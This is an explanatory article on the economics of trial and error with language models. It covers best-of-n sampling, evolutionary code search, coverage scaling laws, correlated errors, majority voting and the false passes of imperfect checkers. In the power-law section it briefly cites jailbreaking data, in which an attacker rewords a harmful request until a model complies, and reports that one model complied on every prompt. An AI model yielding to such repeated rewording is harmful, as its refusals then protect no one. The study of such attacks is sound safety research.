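# Many cheap AI attempts: parallel sampling, evolutionary search and the economics of trial and error

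## What attempts, scores and selection are

Parallel sampling and evolutionary search are two ways of getting an answer out of a language model by trial and error. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, rarely gives the same answer twice to the same question. In parallel sampling, a user, or more often a program acting for the user, puts one question to the model many times and keeps the answer that does best on a test. Evolutionary search repeats this in a loop, in which the model writes variations on the better answers and the test scores them. It deliberately resembles breeding and takes much of its vocabulary from the genetic algorithms of the 1970s. Both methods pay for many attempts, most of them useless, to get one good one. Whether that is worth the money depends on how often an attempt succeeds, what each attempt costs, and how much it costs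 to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

### Sampling, temperature and tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it writes them one at a time. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) break the process into two steps. The model first computes a probability for each token that might come next, based on all the text so far, including the user's question (the prompt). It then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The two steps repeat until the model draws a token that marks the end. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and one complete answer or program it produces is a sample, or an attempt.

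The same prompt can give different answers because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 99% at every step, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have only about one chance in 23,000 (0.99 to the power 1,000) of using the most likely token every time. Most departures are harmless, such as a synonym or a different variable name. But the model computes the next probabilities from the text so far, including every token already drawn, so an early departure can determine much of what follows. A program that opens with the comment "hexagonal layout" will very probably go on to build a hexagonal layout.

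A setting named temperature controls how far the draws stray from the likeliest token. The model first gives each candidate token *i* a raw score $z_i$. A function named softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities, and the temperature *T* divides them beforehand:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the first rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%, while at 2 the probabilities are closer together, at 51%, 31% and 19%. As the temperature nears zero, the model picks the most likely token every time and repeated attempts become near copies of one another, which defeats the purpose of repeating them. High temperatures, which flatten the distribution, also cause problems. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) note in their lecture slides *Language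 Models* that peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text.

The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), who describe DeepMind's system for programming contests in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, observed that the best temperature rose as they drew more samples, although solve rates changed little over a wide range of temperatures. For more variety, they also asked for half the programs in Python and half in C++, and put randomly chosen topic tags and difficulty ratings into the prompts. Varying the prompt matters more now that some models no longer use the temperature setting. OpenRouter (2026), a service through which developers reach many companies' models, warns that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. Such a model's answers still vary, but users who want more variety have to ask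 for it in the prompt.

Tokens are also the unit of price. Providers charge one rate for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for those it writes, and many recent models write out a long stretch of reasoning before the answer, which the user pays for as well. For a sense of scale, 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about four dollars at list price, according to Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*. Their accounting is a useful model of how to measure a search. They add up every token that the search reads or writes, including calls that yield no program at all, and divide by the number of programs tested:

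$$\text{token price of a tested program} = \frac{\text{tokens spent}}{\text{programs tested}}$$

A long prompt raises this figure even if the resulting program is short. Some providers reduce the effect with prompt caching, which discounts any opening part of a prompt that their computers have recently processed. *FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this discount by putting unchanging material at the start of each prompt and the newest material at the end.

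### Evaluators, and which answers are easy to check

Sampling by itself produces only a pile of answers. Whatever scores them is the evaluator, which may be a suite of tests, a simulator, a proof checker, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues write it as a function that takes a candidate *x* and returns two things,

$$E(x) = (s(x), a(x)),$$

where *s* is the score and *a* is any further feedback, such as an error message or the list of tests that failed. Picking the best of a pile needs only *s*. A model that is to repair its own work has use for *a* as well.

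Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. A school can confirm in seconds that a timetable puts no teacher in two rooms at once, but may need weeks to draw one up. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) limits its method to such problems, which it describes as "easy to evaluate" yet typically "hard to solve". Other examples include code with tests, formal proofs written in a language that lets a computer verify each step, and numerical constructions, where the answer is a list of numbers that must satisfy stated conditions.

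These checks differ in strength. A proof checker determines whether a proof establishes the theorem as written, while a test suite checks a program on only some inputs. In programming contests, entrants see a few example tests, and a larger hidden set decides whether the program is right. The AlphaCode team could therefore filter its samples using only the example tests, and it used two separate measures. One counts a problem as solved if any of *k* samples passes the hidden tests. This measures coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, whether or not anyone can identify it. The other measure lets the system submit only ten of the *k* samples, so the system must also choose well.

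An essay, a business plan or a software design that other people must maintain for years has no such test. Either a person judges it, which is slow, or another model does, which can make mistakes. In other cases a test exists but doesn't measure what matters. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes "silent formulation failures", in which a program runs cleanly but solves the wrong problem. For example, a delivery schedule that leaves out the drivers' rest breaks would look better than a correct one because it is shorter. The survey also notes that evolutionary program search has so far succeeded mostly on problems with fast and reliable scoring, such as packing, routing and scheduling.

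A score can be graded or pass/fail. A pass/fail score is enough to pick a correct attempt out of a thousand, but it gives very little guidance to a search that builds on earlier attempts. All failed attempts score the same, so there is no basis for choosing which one to build on.

### The classical genetic algorithm

John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan developed the genetic algorithm in the 1960s and 1970s, and Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1992), first published in 1975, set out a theory of it. Mitchell's *Genetic Algorithms* (1995) describes the simplest version. It starts with a population of random strings of 0s and 1s, each encoding a candidate solution, such as a robot's route to an exit, with two digits for each move. A fitness function scores each string, in this example by how close the robot ends up to the exit. Selection picks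 pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter strings. Crossover cuts both parents at the same place and swaps the ends, so 10000100 and 11111111, cut after the third digit, yield 10011111 and 11100100. Mutation flips each digit with a small probability, perhaps one in a thousand. The offspring replace the old population, and the cycle repeats for 50 to 500 generations or more.

Holland's book has a chapter on the optimal allocation of trials. It begins with the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces two slot machines with unknown odds and must decide how many coins to spend on finding out which is better. Dividing a token budget between new attempts and improvements to old ones is a similar problem.

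### Four procedures on one example

Packing circles in a square has become a standard trial for language-model search, partly because it is so easy to state. The task is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlap, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. An answer is a list of numbers, and Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, point out how straightforward it is to check one automatically. If circle *i* has its centre at $(x_i, y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, the packing is valid when

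$$\min(x_i,\; 1-x_i,\; y_i,\; 1-y_i) \ge r_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad (r_i+r_j)^2 \le (x_i-x_j)^2 + (y_i-y_j)^2$$

for every circle *i* and every other circle *j*. That makes 104 comparisons with the walls and 325 between pairs of circles, which take a computer almost no time. The score is the sum of the radii. Five rows of five circles with radius 0.1 come to 2.5, and a twenty-sixth circle of radius 0.041 fits into one of the gaps, for a total of about 2.541. Better packings exist. The standard prompt of one open system, ShinkaEvolve, gives the model 2.635 as the best known result, together with hints about where to put the large circles.

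In *one attempt*, the model receives the task, writes a program that outputs the 26 centres and radii, and stops. The evaluator runs the program and returns a score or an error. The program may list the coordinates directly, or it may search for them numerically when it runs. Such a search adds more trial and error within the attempt, using ordinary processor time but no tokens. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mainly used Google DeepMind's evolutionary system AlphaEvolve in this way. The model, which is expensive to run, designs a search strategy that then runs cheaply and at scale.

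*Best-of-n* sends the same prompt *n* times and keeps the program with the highest score. A hundred attempts might produce several dozen versions of the grid, some programs that crash, and a few that adjust the circles numerically and score higher. The attempts don't depend on each other, so all hundred can run at once.

*Refinement* returns one program to the model with its score, its error messages and a request to improve it. In Xu and colleagues' version, the prompt contains the task, the best program so far and, if the latest program did worse, that one as well, so that the model can fix the fault instead of repeating it. On the packing task, the model might first let the circles differ in size, then add an optimiser to shift their centres. These steps have to happen in order. A search that begins with a grid may also spend its whole budget making small improvements to that grid.

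*Evolutionary search* keeps many scored programs in an archive. At each step it picks one or a few of them, usually with a preference for high scores, puts them into the prompt and asks the model for a new program. The evaluator scores this proposal, which then goes into the archive and may become a parent in its turn. Chen and colleagues write the loop in two lines. With $D_t$ for the archive after *t* steps, *C* for the rule that builds a prompt from it, and *G* for the model,

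$$x_{t+1} \sim G(\cdot \mid C(D_t)), \qquad D_{t+1} = D_t \cup \{(x_{t+1}, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\}$$

In the first line, the model samples a new program given the prompt. In the second, the program joins the archive with its score and feedback. Holland's terms carry over fairly well. The archive is the population, the score is the fitness, and the rule *C* is the selection. The model's rewriting replaces mutation, and a prompt containing two parents allows something like crossover, such as combining the uneven rows of one program with the optimiser of another. The main difference is that Holland's operators altered strings blindly, whereas a language model makes each change using what it learned in training about code and packing problems.

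The same notation covers the simpler procedures. If *C* ignores the archive and returns only the task, the loop is best-of-n. If *C* always returns the best program so far, the loop is a simple form of refinement. Gideoni and colleagues test a hybrid as one of their baselines. It puts a few earlier programs into the prompt, chosen at random from those that ran without error, so later programs inherit from earlier ones without selection by score.

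### From AlphaCode to the open systems

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) drew up to a million samples for a single contest problem and then filtered them, without feeding any results back to the model. In June 2022, *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues) brought language models into genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. The field had long struggled with random edits, which usually break a program. The paper replaced them with edits from a model trained on records of changes that human programmers had made to their code. A short instruction, such as "Small change to make_walker function", told the model what kind of edit to make. The main experiment evolved Python programs that build simulated walking robots.

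In December 2023, FunSearch (Romera-Paredes and colleagues) applied a loop of this kind to open problems in mathematics. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extended the method from single functions to whole codebases. Google offered it to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, and outside developers soon wrote their own versions. OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve appeared in 2025. *CodeEvolve* (2025) was designed so that people could inspect the search and run it on smaller models with downloadable weights. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) lists several successors from 2026, including EvoX in February, CORAL in April and SwarmResearch in July. Some of these replace the single call to a model with a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands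 over many steps, so a single attempt can be long. In CORAL, several agents work in separate copies of a project and share their best solutions. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), from October, uses agents that design and run their own experiments.

Two designs from the autumn of 2026 focus on cost. In FrugalEvo, by Chen and colleagues, an expensive model proposes strategies and a cheap one writes and refines the code. Xu and colleagues built FlashEvolve to measure what an archive costs. It leaves the archive out of the prompt and uses its tokens for short refinement runs, stopping those that stall and restarting with a different algorithm.

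## How the chance of success grows with independent attempts

Of the four procedures, best-of-n has the simplest arithmetic, because no attempt depends on another. Suppose one attempt solves a given problem with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds:

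$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of a success, 20 give 64% and 59 give 95%. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of attempts that a target chance *P* requires:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If each attempt has a small chance *p* of success, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/*p* attempts and a 99% chance about 4.6/*p*, so a success that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many attempts. When *p* is 5%, every 14 attempts roughly halve the remaining chance of failure. Even when one attempt is correct, an evaluator still has to identify it, and evaluators make mistakes.

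### Problems of unequal difficulty

The *p* in the formula applies to one model, one prompt and one problem. People usually know only an average over many problems, and using that average in the formula overestimates the chance of success. Suppose half the problems in a set have a *p* of 10% and the other half a *p* of 0.1%, so the average is again about 5%. After 59 attempts at each problem, the model would solve 99.8% of the easier half but only 5.7% of the harder half. That is about 53% of the whole set, instead of the 95% the formula gives for the average. Reaching 95% would take about 2,300 attempts at each problem in the harder half.

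Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula applied to an average *p* gives an upper bound on coverage, and that actual coverage falls further below this bound the more the problems vary in difficulty. Extra attempts on easy problems are wasted because the first few have already succeeded, so they can't make up for the hard problems that remain unsolved.

### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

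*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements. It used five sets of tasks: school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), theorems to prove in the proof language Lean (MiniF2F), programming contests (CodeContests) and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Lite). The models ranged in size from a 70-million-parameter Pythia to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each model made up to 10,000 attempts per problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code and the limit was 250.

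To estimate coverage at smaller numbers of attempts, the team did not need to start again. If *c* of *N* stored attempts on a problem are correct, the chance that a random *n* of them include a correct one is

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

and averaging this over the problems gives a smooth curve. For many of the models, coverage rose almost in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts then bought a similar number of additional problems.

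The pattern persists in today's far stronger models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave agents 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. They compared two models small enough to run on a consumer device, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, includes three attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra at each of 29 game tasks. The table's last column gives the number of attempts that would achieve the same coverage if every task had the average *p*.

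| Model and tasks | Attempts | Solved by one attempt | Solved by any attempt | Attempts needed at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (2024) | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% | about 370 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH (2024) | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% | about 310 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite (2024) | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite (2026) | 32 | 42.0% | 85.0% | 3.5 |
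| Tmax-9B, TBLite (2026) | 32 | 55.1% | 84.0% | 2.3 |
| GLM-5.2, TBLite (2026) | 32 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 1.9 |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (2026) | 32 | 31.5% | 61.8% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6-Astra, CUA-SWE games (2026) | 3 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 2.0 |

Extra attempts raise success rates a lot. With 32 attempts, Tmax-9B nearly matches a single attempt by GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (62.3%) and beats it on the easier TBLite. But 32 attempts help only as much as two to four would if all tasks were equally hard, because many of them go to tasks that the model solves almost every time or almost never. On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 in 29. On another, they succeeded in 0 and 26. Similarly, GPT-6-Astra solved 34.5% of the game tasks on all three attempts, whereas the same 37.9% chance of success on every task would predict about 5%.

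Coverage can also overstate a model's ability if lucky guesses count as solutions, which is a risk on word problems, where only the final number matters. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to GSM8K problems and found it valid in more than 90% of cases. This is reassuring for a fairly capable model on easy problems, but it is weaker evidence that Pythia-160M's 57% coverage on MATH reflects valid reasoning.

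### Why coverage follows a power law

On any single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with *n*, by a constant factor per attempt. But the average failure rate over many problems falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of *n*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to the hardest problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

The derivation is short if *p* varies between problems according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its density at *p* is proportional to

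$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

so a small *a* piles up problems near *p* = 0. The share of problems still unsolved after *n* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^n over this density. Multiplying the density by (1 − *p*)^n merely turns the exponent *b* − 1 into *b* + *n* − 1, which leaves a standard integral:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,\frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}\,dp = \frac{B(a,\,b+n)}{B(a,b)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,n^{-a}$$

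*B* is the constant that makes the density add up to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The approximation holds for large *n*. The failure rate falls as *n* to the power −*a*, and *b* affects only the constant factor.

A rougher argument gives the same exponent. After *n* attempts, the model has probably solved the problems whose *p* is well above 1/*n* and has probably not solved those whose *p* is well below it. If the density of *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) near zero, the share of problems with *p* below 1/*n* is proportional to (1/*n*)^*a*.

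Halving the failure rate takes twice as many attempts if the exponent *a* is 1, four times as many if *a* is 0.5 and 16 times as many if *a* is 0.25. For example, a Beta distribution with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 9.5 has an average *p* of 5%. With this distribution, 59 attempts per problem solve about 63% of the problems, and solving 95% takes about 3,700.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies a density of this shape near zero. They checked the account against the Pythia results on MATH and against earlier data on jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a harmful request until a model complies. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreaking data, because its failures to comply fell faster than any power of *n*. The model had complied with all 159 prompts within the permitted number of tries, so no nearly impossible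 prompts slowed the decline. The power law thus depends on the set of problems as much as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect it is common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty.

This makes forecasting from a small trial risky. A problem that 32 attempts have failed to solve could still have a *p* as high as 9%, or it could have a *p* of one in a million. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual shortcut of fitting a straight line to the first part of the curve on logarithmic axes. If the failure rate is a sum of two power laws, the faster-falling term dominates at small *n* and the slower one at large *n*, so the line has the wrong slope. They instead fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem and give the hardest problems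 more of the trial attempts. Their forecasts came closer to the true curves, which they measured with 10,000 attempts per problem. The method requires independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to refinement, where each attempt depends on the last.

### The best of *n* graded scores

Graded scores need a different calculation, since there is no single event called success. Suppose that the scores of the attempts follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. All *n* scores lie below a level *x* with probability Φ(*x*)^n, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The average of the highest score follows from this:

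$$E[\max] = \mu + \sigma\, m_n, \qquad m_n = \int x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The value of *m* is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

In the circle-packing task, suppose the scores of a model's valid programs are normally distributed with a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 10 would then score about 2.546 on average, the best of 100 about 2.575 and the best of 1,000 about 2.597. The best known result, 2.635, lies 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one attempt in 300,000 would reach it. Real scores are lumpier, because many programs produce the same grid and a few contain a better idea, so the normal curve is only a rough guide to the extremes.

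If no two scores tie, the chance that the *k*th attempt beats all earlier ones is exactly 1/*k* whatever the distribution of scores, since each of the first *k* is equally likely to be the best. A run of 1,000 attempts will therefore produce, on average, six or seven new best scores after the first, mostly early on. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) use this fact in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* to limit how many answers need a correctness check.

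Correlation between attempts reduces the gain. Suppose each score is a sum of two parts,

$$X_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

where *Z* is common to every attempt on the problem, such as a misunderstanding that the model always brings to it, and ε is fresh each time. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between two attempts is then ρ. Choosing the best attempt means choosing the largest ε. It can do nothing about *Z*, which averages out to zero over many problems, so the expected best score is

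$$E[\max] = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_n$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 attempts is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of 16 independent attempts. At 0.75, it is half as far above the mean as the best of 100 independent attempts, and about the same as the best of six independent ones.

### Why attempts repeat each other's mistakes

Repeated attempts at one prompt are independent in the narrow sense that the computer draws each one afresh. Bay and Yearick tested this on stored answers from five sessions of 256 attempts per problem. After allowing for chance, they found that a problem's success rate barely changed from session to session, with a correlation of about 0.0007. Attempts are still correlated because they share the same model, training and problem wording. If the model misreads a question, it will probably misread it again on the next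 draw.

Statisticians measure the effect with a formula from survey research, where members of one household tend to give similar answers. An average of *n* attempts whose errors correlate at ρ is as precise as an average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and however large *n* becomes, this figure never exceeds 1/ρ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two draws from the same small model correlated at 0.906, so 30 draws were worth about 1.1 independent ones. The result is similar when models rate answers instead of producing them. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on the main benchmark.

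Training can make the repetition worse. Developers take a base model, which has learned to continue text, and train it further on worked solutions or reward it for correct answers. This often raises the success rate of a single attempt but lowers coverage at many attempts. To study why, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained small models to trace a path through a branching graph. Nothing at the first branch showed which way led to the target, but the training examples contained only the correct route. Single-attempt success rose steadily during training, while coverage at many attempts rose and then fell, because the models had learned to commit to one branch with high confidence, right or wrong. When the team wrote the same solutions backwards, from target to start, there was no choice to make and coverage stayed near 100%.

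A second experiment mixed two styles of solution to school mathematics problems, half in words and half in Python code. When each training problem came with only one style, the model became sure of a single style for each question, and coverage at many attempts dropped sharply. Coverage held up when each problem came with both styles, although the overall mixture was the same. Making the model vary its opening tokens recovered some of the lost coverage without retraining. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting coverage at up to 256 attempts next to the single-attempt rate, because reinforcement learning can move the two in opposite directions. The usual leaderboards report single attempts, so they aren't a reliable guide to choosing a model for mass sampling.

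### What makes attempts differ

Variety matters most on the problems a model nearly always fails. In the earlier set, *p* was 10% on some problems and 0.1% on the others. If a change of settings moved these to 6% and 0.5%, the average *p* would fall from about 5% to about 3%, so a single attempt would be less likely to succeed. But coverage after 59 attempts would rise from 53% to about 61%.

*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) reports cases in which a higher temperature reduced the quality of a single draw but raised the number of useful results across many. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) compared 12 temperatures between 0.6 and 3.0 on HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises. Coverage at a hundred or more attempts rose to 91% at a temperature of 2.6, then fell steeply as the model began to draw invalid tokens. The correct programs remained similar in structure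 at every temperature. Fine-tuning the model for variety produced more varied programs and coverage about five points higher, although the uncertainty ranges of the two coverage figures overlap.

The evidence for varying prompts is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. AlphaCode used random tags and two programming languages, but a recent test in mathematics found no gain. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) entered OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a contest of 50 olympiad-level problems, with eight attempts per problem and a vote to pick the answer. The plain set-up averaged 39.3 correct over 21 runs. Three mixtures of prompts that told the model to try small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first scored 40, 40 and 38. Using any one of these strategies for all eight attempts scored between 36 and 39. Most of the varied-prompt scores come from single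 runs, and the plain runs alone ranged from 34 to 42, so the small differences mean little. The test also measured accuracy under voting, where a weaker prompt can take votes from the correct answer, rather than coverage, where one success is enough. Asking directly for something new isn't dependable either. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* showed the model its earlier outputs and told it not to repeat them, but the set of useful results did not reliably grow.

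Mixing models can do more if they fail on different problems. Suppose a second model has the same values of *p* but finds the first model's hard half easy and its easy half hard. Thirty attempts from each would solve 96% of the set, against 53% for 60 attempts from either alone. If both models found the same problems hard, mixing them would add nothing. Real models fall in between. In the study of rough estimates, errors correlated at 0.591 between different models, which is well below 0.906 but far from zero. At that level, 30 different models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar figure for nine judge models from seven families, whose shared errors made them equivalent to about two independent votes.

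### How many attempts each use can absorb

The number of attempts worth making depends on what they are for. Bay and Yearick distinguish three uses: estimating an average, choosing an answer without a reliable check, and producing at least one correct attempt for an evaluator to pick out.

Estimating how often a model succeeds on a type of problem takes very few attempts per problem, and money is better spent on new problems than on more attempts at the same ones. Two attempts at the same problem tend to agree because they share its difficulty. In the logs from *Large Language Monkeys*, this correlation, ρ, lies between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as much information about the average success rate as two attempts at separate problems. The effective number of independent attempts at one problem cannot exceed 1/ρ, a limit Bay and Yearick call the correlation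 ceiling. At a correlation of 0.5, a second attempt raises the effective number from 1 to 1.33, and ten attempts raise it only to 1.82.

The ceiling applies to conclusions about problems beyond the ones in the test. Sarkar and Baichoo point out that a benchmark is usually a fixed list of questions, and that someone who wants only the average over that list can test every question equally often. Differences between questions then no longer add to the error. At 64 attempts, those differences account for about three quarters of the variance in whether the chosen answer is correct.

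When the answer is chosen by vote, accuracy levels off after a few dozen attempts. With enough attempts, the most frequent answer is the one the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is right. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. They measured it on 500 MATH problems with 256 attempts each from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45% by about 64 attempts and then stalled, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, reached 88%. The 256 attempts at a typical problem produced only about 13 distinct answers.

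Adding votes can even make the result worse. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and spreads the rest over many other answers. A vote among 100 attempts is then right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never, although about 300 of those attempts are correct. If the most common wrong answer came up only 20% of the time, a vote among 1,000 would almost always be right, even though most attempts would still be wrong.

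A learned scoring model can do better or worse than a vote, depending on how well it ranks the answers, but its accuracy also tends to level off as attempts increase. Across 185 sets of scored answers, Sarkar and Baichoo found that the typical accuracy curve came within about three percentage points of its best by the tenth attempt. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of the selected answer went from 37.87% to 37.99%. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern with many more attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts at MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best of three selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

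Finding one correct attempt has no such ceiling when a dependable evaluator can recognise it. Coverage keeps rising, at the slow pace of the power law, towards the share of problems on which *p* is above zero. In the organisers' tests for the olympiad-level contest, gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of 50 problems within 20 attempts and about 49 within 100, while Nitarach's best vote reached 42. Whether the later attempts are worth their price depends on the cost per success. Some problems will not be solved in any affordable number of attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, all eight Pythia models failed every CodeContests problem even with 10,000 attempts at each, which Brown and colleagues attribute to how little code was in the models' training data.

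## How the best attempt is chosen, and when the choice misleads

A user needs one answer, so the usefulness of coverage depends on the selector, the method of picking that answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish verification, which accepts or rejects each attempt on its own, from ranking, which compares attempts and returns the best. With verification, the user can stop at the first attempt that passes, and if none passes, has a sign that they may all be wrong. Ranking always returns an attempt, even when every attempt is wrong.

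| Selector | How it works | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Checks each attempt against the whole requirement | A requirement that a computer can check completely, such as a theorem in Lean or the circle-packing inequalities | The formal requirement may differ from what the user meant |
| Tests | Run each program on a list of inputs and accept it if every output is right | Known correct outputs for those inputs | Wrong programs pass if their faults lie outside the list |
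| Majority vote | Groups identical answers and returns the largest group | Short answers that a program can match | The model's most common answer may be wrong |
| Reward model | Scores every attempt and returns the highest | Many pairs of answers, labelled with the one people preferred | Unusual answers can earn high scores they don't deserve |
| Model as judge | A prompt asks a language model to grade each attempt or compare two | A capable judge and clear criteria | Plausible wrong answers pass, and different judges often make the same mistakes |

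Exact checkers are scarce. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers that used some form of verification, and eight had exact checkers, all of them proof checkers. The others relied mostly on tests or on judge models, some of which used a checklist or a fixed set of constraints instead of making an overall judgment.

A majority vote can choose the right answer without a true majority, because that answer only has to be the most common one. Bay and Yearick found that the small model whose vote levelled off at 45% on MATH problems got more than half of its attempts right on only 20% of the problems. Voting falls less far short of coverage when a stronger model answers easier questions. With up to 10,000 attempts at each GSM8K problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage and 87% accuracy by vote.

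### The arithmetic of false passes

Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and that the checker passes every right attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 99 pass as well. About half of the accepted attempts are therefore wrong, and drawing a million attempts instead multiplies both groups by a hundred and leaves the share unchanged. In general, if *p* is the chance that an attempt is right and *f* the chance that a wrong attempt passes,

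$$\text{share of accepted attempts that are right} = \frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

The share of accepted attempts that are right depends on how *f* compares with *p*, and the number of attempts doesn't affect it. With the same checker, 92% of accepted attempts are right when *p* is 10%, but only 9% when *p* is 0.1%. Mass sampling is justified when successes are rare, which is also when the checker must be strictest.

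Wrongly rejecting good attempts is usually less harmful than accepting bad ones, since the user can generate more. But if the checker in the first example also rejected half of the right attempts, only about a third of the attempts it accepted would be right.

When problems vary in difficulty, the share of returned answers that are wrong grows with the number of attempts allowed. In the set from the previous section, *p* is 10% for half the problems and 0.1% for the rest. Suppose a checker passes 1% of wrong attempts and the user returns the first attempt that passes. About 16% of the returned answers are then wrong with a limit of one attempt per problem, 35% with a limit of 59 and 50% with a limit of 1,000. Most of the easy problems are answered early, so later attempts mainly add false passes on the hard ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit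 for this set is about 23 attempts. At 1,000, almost all the benefit is gone, even if the attempts are free.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real programs. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, and ran those that passed the original tests on much longer test suites for the same exercises. Programs from weaker models failed the longer tests more often. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that converted every number to an integer passed because the original tests contained only integers. For the weaker models, even the programs that had passed the original tests were less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, and drawing more programs could not close that gap.

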